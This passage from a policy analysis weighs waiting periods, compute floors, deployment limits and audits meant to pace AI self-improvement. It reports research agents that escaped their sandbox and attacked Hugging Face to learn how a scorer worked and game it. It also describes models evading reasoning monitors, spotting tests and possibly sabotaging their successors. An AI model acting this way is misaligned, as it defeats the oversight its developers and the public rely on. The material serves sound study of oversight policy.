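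Using the group's modelling, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for 60 to 90 days also assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

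The same modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly low. The 14-day wait is shorter than the pretraining delay but would apply to every new frontier model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once, while other research continues.

As Gould and Bostock point out, Amodei has written that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The waits he proposes would delay those capabilities by less than a year. By the corrected formula, a one-year delay requires a lag of nearly seven months, and a two-year delay requires more than fifteen. An agency with the power to extend the wait could achieve these delays, but it would have to more than double the 90 days for even a one-year delay.

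### The case for a waiting period

AI Futures Project argues that a waiting period has larger effects when takeoff is fast, and therefore more dangerous. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development might accept the rule for that reason, since they would expect it to have little effect. Under the corrected formula, the effect is larger in a fast takeoff as a proportion of the original time. With a three-month wait, a tenfold rise that would have taken six months takes eleven, while one that would have taken five years takes only 11% longer. The added time is similar in both cases, roughly five months in the fast one and six and a half in the slow one, but it makes up far more of the time available to prepare when takeoff is fast.

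A waiting period also delays sabotage. A model that helps to build its successor could try to pass on its own goals, or leave a flaw in the code that checks the successor's behaviour. Fist and Khan raise this danger in an analysis for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of whether to pace self-improvement. They point to OpenAI's July incident and argue that models with more responsibility for their successors would have more room to do harm, for example by undermining safeguards. Under a nine-month rule, the models doing the research are always nine months behind the most capable ones, so an AI capable of subtle sabotage would start working on its successors later.

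The wait only helps if people use it to look for problems. annawang would lengthen it over time because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that appear only when many copies work together, when a model works on a long task, or when it keeps memories between tasks. A 14-day wait is too short to watch a model complete a three-week task.

At present, a model has usually begun speeding up research before the public sees it. Fist and Khan say that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, and worry that faster progress would widen this gap and give one company an outsized advantage. A long waiting period before a company could use a new model for its own research would probably reverse the order, because the company would have more reason to sell the model in the meantime. Governments and other outsiders would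 then have some months to learn what the model can do before it helps build a stronger one. The rules don't require release, however, and a company worried about copying or misuse could still keep its model private.

### What counts as research, and when the clock starts

An auditor has to decide whether an engineer who asks a model for help is doing AI research. Designing a new training method clearly counts and fixing the customer billing page clearly doesn't, but much of the work lies in between. For example, a company may use the same software for moving data between chips to serve customers and to run experiments. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these judgements with some practice.

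annawang avoids most of them by forbidding all internal use apart from safety testing until the wait is over. This is much simpler to apply, but lawyers and accountants at the company would also have to wait for the new model, even though they pose no danger of an intelligence explosion.

Exemptions for safety work have the same problem as compute floors, because safety research overlaps with capability research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work, and Tech Trenches objects to this. The blogger compares the 14-day promise to a file of rules for a coding agent, having watched one such agent ignore a rule in capital letters.

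Without any exemption, though, safety researchers would have to study new models with old tools. AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. It also suggests combining the rule with a compute floor for published safety research. New models could help with that research, since everyone would see the results, but not with any other safety research.

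Deciding when the waiting period should start is hard because a model can be useful before its training ends. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training. If the period starts when training ends, and the rule covers only finished models, staff could use a nearly finished checkpoint for research for weeks beforehand. If it starts at an early checkpoint, the company could register a weak version, wait out the period while training continues, and then use the strong version immediately.

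annawang's answer is to give each checkpoint its own clock. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and the wait for that checkpoint runs from the day of filing. Training may continue in the meantime. A stricter rule could also forbid the developer to train the next checkpoint, but annawang rejects this because companies would then save fewer checkpoints for testing, and new methods would pile up while training stood still.

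A company could also avoid a rule that covers only significantly more capable models by making small improvements. If the threshold is 5 index points, the company could produce five models, each 4 points better than the last, and end up 20 points ahead without waiting. annawang's design compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so the second model would be 8 points ahead and would have to wait.

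A fixed wait may also delay a company less than it appears to. If a company already spends two weeks testing a model before its researchers may use it, a 14-day rule changes nothing unless testing finishes early. The rule could still be useful when a rival releases a better model and managers want to shorten the tests. For emergencies, annawang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model that the new one could counter. A legislative or standards body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

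### Whether the loop is strong enough to need a limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and gave this as one of two reasons for slowing down. The best outside evidence came two months later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining company data on models, staff and compute, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

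Anthropic's models were estimated to have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but this figure is highly uncertain.

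The estimate depends heavily on the method. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different treatments of the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 if other laboratories' models are included. METR warns that the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the estimate could also understate future acceleration if AI takes over more research tasks. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

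Outsiders can't fully check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal, saying the details could show others how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. For now, people do the research with AI's help, which is a long way from full recursive self-improvement.

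Fist and Khan give reasons why the loop may stay weak. Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Even if companies automate more and more research tasks, a shortage of compute or diminishing returns to research could keep progress at its current rate. Gains in mathematics and programming might also not carry over to messier work without clear answers. Fist and Khan accept that progress towards full automation is fast, and cite a simple METR forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But they think it is much less clear how much this will speed up capabilities.

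Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public figures look flat only because they leave out unreleased models. Released models alone can be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. If he is right, public benchmarks will show an acceleration months late. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about this, having changed its mind several times during the assessment.

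How much a cap on AI's part in research would slow development depends as much on what caused the recent acceleration as on its size. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, capping the models used in research at their October 2025 level would cut Anthropic's pace from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.2 times, or 62% of today's speed. If AI's share is below half, as Tadepalli thinks, the same cap would leave at least 76% of today's speed, and a compute limit would be a better way to slow the rest. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle which share is right, since most research compute goes to experiments. Under either estimate, a complete ban on using AI in research would slow it further than the cap, because staff already had some help from AI before October 2025.

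A waiting period slows research much less at today's pace. If research speed has doubled steadily over the past year, entirely because of AI, a 14-day wait leaves about 97% of that speed and a 90-day wait about 84%. People therefore have little reason to fear these rules if they think the loop is weak, and good reason to find them inadequate if they think it is strong. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), says nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Some critics want a ban on superintelligence instead.

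The Institute for Progress would prepare for a limit now and impose it only if the danger becomes clearer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a threshold were crossed, the government would encourage companies to move staff and compute from the riskiest work to safety research and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that slowing development would do more good than harm, so they want any measure taken now to have few downsides even if automation never becomes dangerous.

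Setting thresholds in advance might let the two camps agree on a rule even if they disagree about the future. But someone has to notice when research crosses the threshold, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

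## How limits on development differ from limits on deployment

Most limits that companies apply today restrict customers, while staff keep using the model and training the next one. A waiting period can do the opposite, letting customers use a new model before the company's own researchers are allowed to.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after classing it as Critical, but limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

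### The deployment limits in use

A usage quota limits how much a customer can use a model, for example by capping the number of messages per day or the amount of reasoning per message. Companies use quotas largely to share out scarce chips, but quotas also slow down abuse that requires many exchanges, such as distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers. ChinaTalk mentions a campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges. Under a hypothetical quota of 10,000 exchanges per account per month, 1,000 accounts would need about 15 months to reach that total. A quota works only if the company can stop one customer from opening thousands of accounts, and it doesn't stop a hacker who needs only one good answer.

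Developers also train models to refuse some requests. Astra will review code for security flaws and write patches, but it refuses to write a working attack that proves a flaw is real, according to OpenAI's launch text in Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Separate programs called filters inspect requests and answers, and can catch what the model lets through. OpenAI improved Astra's safeguards to take several conversations into account, which should help against a customer who splits an attack into innocent-looking pieces.

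Vetted access gives trusted organisations some of what the public can't have. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, without the cyber filters. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. In a test of requests for advanced security work, ordinary Sol answered 1.5%, Sol through Daybreak Blue 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test because Sol itself still refused nearly every request. Removing them matters more for routine defensive work, such as investigating break-ins, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

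Even a vetted customer can be careless or be hacked. OpenAI also lets companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into security products for their own clients, so it partly relies on those companies to prevent misuse.

In a staged release, the developer widens access one group at a time and can fix problems while few people are affected. Astra went first to organisations in Daybreak, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That left little time to find problems, but the delay still annoyed customers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the rollout (TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* covers the complaints). Governments sometimes want staged releases too. In June, the Trump administration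 asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026).

A release delay keeps a finished model from everyone outside the company, while a pretraining delay postpones the model's creation. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, says Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. This hold is separate from the company's six-week delay of pretraining, but the two are easy to confuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), for example, describes the six weeks as a delay of release.

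Withdrawing a model is more disruptive after its release than before. In July OpenAI deactivated and encrypted a research model and restricted its own researchers' access to it, but no customers were using that model. Withdrawing a popular product would immediately break other companies' software that depends on it, which is a good reason to be strict before release.

### The Hugging Face attack

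OpenAI withdrew that model because agents running on it had broken into Hugging Face during a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May and June the company was training several research models that it never meant to release. Agents running on these models found ways to contact each other and reach the internet, although OpenAI had disabled both in many of the training exercises. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared software service. The people in charge of the repair didn't realise what the agents had been using it for, and the cybersecurity tests resumed.

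In the main test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and they rarely gave up, even on tasks that may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board, 93% were among those 198.

OpenAI (2026) at first described the attack as an attempt to steal the solutions. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' written reasoning and disagreed. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents had quickly found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks as intended, but worried that the automatic scorer would notice. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't check how a model had found its answer, so the agents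 gained nothing from the attack.

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also played a smaller role.

OpenAI had run the test without the filters it uses for customers, because they would have hidden how well the model could hack. It also hadn't run the monitors that read models' written reasoning. That omission is harder to defend, because a monitor that alerts staff doesn't interfere with the test until someone steps in. OpenAI estimates that its later monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate after studying the attack in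 detail.

No ordinary deployment limit could have prevented the attack, because the model mainly responsible was never going to have customers. Holding the test's agents to customers' quotas might have helped, since OpenAI had let some agents reason far longer than any customer could, and the agents that used the most reasoning drove the attack. But a quota would also have made the test understate what the model could do.

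Several of the proposed development limits would have failed too. The research model was comparable in scale to Sol, so a cap on training compute that allowed Sol would probably have allowed it too. Waiting periods usually exempt safety testing, as annawang's design does, and this was a safety test. A compute floor would have left plenty of chips for the test.

A rule that required isolation and working monitors before any test of a model with this much hacking ability could have stopped the attack or cut it short. An incident tripwire could have done the same. If the first unauthorised internet access in late May had automatically halted the work, OpenAI would have had more than six weeks to find the problem before the break-in. OpenAI has since adopted a rule similar to the first, which requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training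 or testing. Models in Astra's class must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use them, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

### Which limit works against which danger

| Danger | Limits on deployment | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Restrict who can ask for what | Postpone more dangerous models but leave current ones on sale |
| Theft of the model | Make distillation harder but don't protect the weights | Leave less to steal while security improves |
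| Harm during training or testing | Almost no effect | Can require isolation and monitoring, or stop the work |
| Loss of control through internal deployment | Almost no effect | Can restrict which models staff use, and for what |
| Social disruption | Delay each model's arrival | Delay later models while existing ones continue to spread |

Deployment limits work best against misuse because they can be selective. Astra can refuse to write an attack and still help the same customer with a spreadsheet, while a development limit would delay both abilities. But this protection fails if someone steals the weights, since a thief can run the model without filters and train away its refusals.

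A stolen model could also help the thief build stronger ones, because a thief with AI that can do research would no longer need a talented workforce. Clymer, Duan and colleagues make this point in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a paper that grew out of a workshop of 20 experts. They think securing models against the most capable attackers would take years. Tripwires based on dangerous abilities come too late to help with this, as Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also notes. Slowing development earlier gives security staff time to catch up.

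Clymer and colleagues worry that AI agents inside a company could falsify safety experiments or use the company's chips for unauthorised research. A company could keep a model from the public for a year without reducing either risk. Some protections, such as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra for unauthorised actions, work both inside a company and after public release.

The evidence about Astra is mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it set off about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether it was safe. These doubts apply to Astra's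 work for customers and at least as much to its work inside OpenAI, where it could affect the next model.

Neither kind of limit does much to reduce disruption from existing models. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the most advanced models and wouldn't stop adopting AI because of a slowdown. If their use of today's models puts people out of work, it will continue to do so under a cap on training.

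The order in which people get access to a new ability can matter more than the date. Ben Colman of Reality Defender, a company that detects AI-generated fakes, says that new abilities turn up in fraud against bank call centres three to six months after release. Attackers adapt in weeks, while banks have to go through procurement. If release is delayed by three months for everyone, both sides still get the model on the same day, so the banks gain no head start unless they can prepare during the delay. Giving the banks access three months before everyone else would help them more.

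### Why a release delay doesn't slow capability growth

A release delay restricts what an AI company may sell, but the company can keep training models and use the unreleased one for research. For this reason, ChinaTalk says that holding new models back for testing "isn't pacing", although US regulation seems to be heading toward such delays. A delay may affect Chinese developers, who learn from released models, more than the company itself.

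The delay might even speed up research slightly. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and has set aside another tenth to serve its new model. If it uses that tenth for research during the delay, research goes about 10% faster under the square-root formula. But the company also loses sales that would have paid for more chips later. Which effect is larger depends on the company and the length of the delay.

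Delaying a model's release widens the gap between what the company has and what the public knows. ChinaTalk's analysis estimates that leading American companies are about two months further ahead than their releases suggest. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a two-month gap means the company's model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the public's best model can. A six-month release delay would widen that gap to eight months, or two doublings. When the public's best model can complete 12-hour tasks, the company's could then complete 48-hour tasks instead of 17-hour ones.

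The gap grows with the speed of progress even if the delay stays the same. If task length doubled every two months, an eight-month delay would produce a 16-fold gap. A development limit narrows the gap by slowing progress. If it stretched the doubling time to eight months, the same delay would produce only a twofold gap.

Legislators, customers and outside researchers would then base their decisions on models that the company had long surpassed. Clymer and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the US and UK government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track those in internal use. They recommended that developers quickly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models in internal use. If this were required, a government could learn about a dangerous model while its release was delayed, although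 the public still might not.

A release delay still helps when the developer can fix the problem before customers get the model. OpenAI used the weeks before Astra's release to strengthen its protections against misuse, and customers got a safer product.

### What each kind of limit costs

A deployment limit costs money immediately, because the developer has already paid to train the model. Suppose a company earns $4 billion a month and a new model would add $1 billion a month. Holding the finished model back for three months costs $3 billion in sales, starting on the day it could have been released. If the company instead starts training three months late, it keeps earning $4 billion a month and loses the $3 billion later, when the model would have been ready. Meanwhile, it can rent out the idle chips or use them to serve more customers, as AI Futures Project suggests.

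Customers get the model three months late in both cases. Under the release delay, the company has a finished model during those three months, which someone could steal or which could cause harm inside the company. But researchers can study that model, which they couldn't do if its development had been delayed, and the company can end the delay early if the tests go well.

Restricting only some of a model's functions sacrifices less than holding back the whole model, but the loss can still be considerable. OpenAI sees selling AI for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream, according to Fortune (2026), yet only a handful of partners have full access to its strongest model for that work. Defenders outside that group also lose the benefit of full access. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it wanted.

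People who favour limits on development often say the public would lose little, because existing models still have so much unused value. Rodriguez argues that today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy, and that people could keep using ChatGPT exactly as they do now if companies stopped building anything stronger tomorrow. Mikhailov agrees that most business customers aren't close to using the full capacity of the advanced models, but she concludes that companies preparing to sell shares have a financial reason to ease off training, which costs billions, and sell what they already have.

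Average customers may not bring in most of the revenue. PYMNTS cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of AI companies' business revenue. If those heavy users also want the newest models, a development limit would cost AI companies more than Mikhailov suggests.

The benefits of using old models more are also limited. Another year of using OpenAI's weaker models might not have produced the mathematical results that came with a stronger one. If a future model could find a treatment for a disease, delaying that model by a year would leave patients without the treatment for another year. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody knows who those patients are. It is also hard to estimate because nobody knows which discoveries need a stronger model and which only need better use of an existing one.

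I think the unused value of existing models is a good argument for a delay of months, when customers would still be learning to use the models they have, but the argument gets weaker with every year a limit lasts.

### What existing law reaches

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers, and they mostly concern release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP of training compute, so the Commission may hear about a large run before it ends. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Once a developer sells a model in the EU, it must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the model's development. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A research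 model that a company never sells, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack, would probably fall outside most of these rules.

California's law, SB 53, covers more of what happens inside a company but gives the state much weaker powers. It applies to developers once they start training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. The law doesn't let the state stop a training run or block a release, but the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

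A voluntary tripwire has some legal force in California. If a company's framework says it will pause training at a certain threshold and the company doesn't, the state can take it to court. But the company can rewrite the framework first, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

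New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They therefore require developers to disclose what happens during training and internal use, but do not limit it. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws' effects will depend heavily on how states apply them, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to influence other governments.

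The US government has no comparable law. In June, it influenced the release of GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI to stagger it. Amodei has to ask Congress for the limits he wants on self-improvement, The National reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Until Congress or a state passes such a law, American developers decide for themselves how fast to train new models and how much to use them internally.

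## Checking that a limit is kept

If a law limited training or internal deployment, somebody would have to check what goes on inside a company's offices and data centres. The difficulty depends on what the limit restricts. The table lists limits from easiest to hardest to check.

| What the limit restricts | What an examiner must observe | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used | How many chips the company has, how fast they are and how long they run | The company may have chips that nobody knows about |
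| Division of compute | What each job on those chips is for | Many jobs serve more than one purpose |
| Which model does which work | Records of what staff ask each model to do | Someone has to judge what counts as AI research |
| Test results | Scores for every internal model, including unfinished ones | A test may understate what the model can do |
| Assessed risk | Safeguards, emergency plans and evidence about the models' behaviour | No measurement settles who is right |

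An inspector may be able to check a cap on operations by counting chips, without access to the company's software. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 of them can do at most about 7.8 × 10^25 in 90 days. That cluster can't have exceeded a cap of 10^26 FLOP in that time, whatever it was running.

A limit on assessed risk is the hardest to check, because events hardly ever show whether an estimate was right. A company that ran a 3% risk of catastrophe every month would have a 69% chance of getting through a year without one, compared with 89% for a company that kept to AI Futures Project's limit of 1% a month. A year without a catastrophe is therefore very weak evidence that a company has kept the limit.

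Outside reviewers can at least catch a weak argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

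Risk limits are also easier to abuse than compute limits. AI Futures Project points out that a compute limit applies to all frontier companies equally, and that if a company bribes officials to ignore a violation, the records can expose them. Under a risk limit, an assessor can treat a company too harshly or too leniently, and nobody can prove that the judgement was biased.

### Embedded evaluators

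An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner with an employee's access to a developer's systems. In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in such evaluators, and Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent evaluations.

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. An evaluator that profits from such business has a reason to assess the laboratory leniently.

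Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what Amodei promised. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish without permission, and Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Anthropic compares the researchers to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, though a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose to end its inspections.

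On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether monitoring would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, some for the public |
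| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |

Outside evaluators can examine unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. This right matters because Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

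Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors can't read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to each other. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

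Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI promised to spend no more than 15% of its compute on capability research, these assessments probably wouldn't reveal whether it had kept the promise.

Evaluators also need enough time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI. The researchers had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

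### Accounts, network taps and chip registries

A compute account works like a financial one. The company lists its chips, assigns every chip-hour to a purpose, and shows that the hours sum to the total available. Suppose it has a million chips and runs them for 30 days, or 720 million chip-hours. It reports 504 million for customers, 180 million for safety research and 36 million for capability research, which exactly meets minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. An auditor checks the customer figure against customers' bills and finds that their use would have taken only 400 million chip-hours. The company then has to explain the other 104 million.

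The auditor also needs evidence that the company can't easily edit. A network tap, which measures or copies the data passing through a cable, can provide some. When a large cluster trains a model, its chips keep exchanging adjustments to the model's numbers. Serving customers mostly means receiving questions and sending back answers, so heavy traffic between machines that supposedly serve separate customers would be suspicious. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because much of it is running the model on tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. The auditor would have to check that the questions came from outside the company.

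Taps could expose customers' private conversations. AI Futures Project thinks technical measures might reduce this risk. It also says AI could do some of the auditing, since people can wipe an AI's memory afterwards.

Within one country, the group expects embedded auditors and government enforcement to be enough, but it suggests software proofs as an extra check. For example, a protected part of a chip can sign a record of the program it has run, and a company would probably have to tamper with its own hardware to fake that record. A government is more likely to try this, so an international agreement would need devices that are harder to tamper with.

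Auditors also need to know which chips exist. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry that would track each chip from the factory to its owner. Sellers would check their buyers' identities, and someone would later verify that the chips were where they should be. The authors compare enforcement to income tax, which employers withhold from wages and auditors check afterwards. The equivalent of withholding is a chip with a built-in limit on the number of operations it can perform. The hardware for this isn't ready yet.

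*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a similar system for enforcing an international limit on training. Governments would move every AI cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres and track new chips to make sure they went nowhere else. Monitoring devices would distinguish training from the use of finished models, while inspectors or tamper-proof cameras watched for physical changes. These devices are still prototypes and need to be able to withstand attacks by governments. If countries didn't trust them, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would also stop the chips' useful work.

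### What employees can report

Employees can notice a violation that never appears in a company's records. AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient to enforce a compute floor if penalties are harsh enough. Suppose 50 people know about a violation and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If fear of losing their jobs lowers each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 39%.

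In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones.

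Apollo's agreement could further discourage employees from reporting a broken limit. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The employee would therefore have to reveal themselves to the company that broke the limit. Effective protection would need at least a confidential way to reach an examiner and a penalty for retaliation.

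### Telling safety research from capability research

Safety research is probably the hardest work for an auditor to classify, because much of it also improves capabilities. AI Futures Project attaches a publication rule to its safety floor, so auditors mainly have to check that the company has published the work, rather than decide whether it is safety or capabilities research.

By default, the company would publish the results of everything it ran on the compute reserved for safety. It would also publish the code, except for parts agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any capability gains became public, so that rivals benefited too.

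For example, a new training method might earn a company $30 million if it stayed secret but only $5 million if rivals also had it. Requiring publication would remove most of the incentive to develop the method on safety compute, but not all of it, because the company has to use that compute either way and the shared method would still make everyone's models stronger. The rule would also need a publication deadline, since a company that published three months late would have a three-month head start.

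The rule's main drawback is that it could make safety research less relevant. Safety researchers who can't use the company's production code might develop a monitor that works well on an older model but fails on the newer model it is needed for. Allowing more secrecy would solve this but make it easier to hide capability research, and AI Futures Project isn't sure how much secrecy to allow.

The group considers another design competitive. Auditors would check privately that the work was safety research and estimate how much any capability findings would improve the company's best models. Regulators would then adjust the safety floor accordingly. This would let researchers use the latest code, but the rule would depend on the kind of judgement that publication is meant to avoid. A company could also meet its floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

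### Ways around a limit

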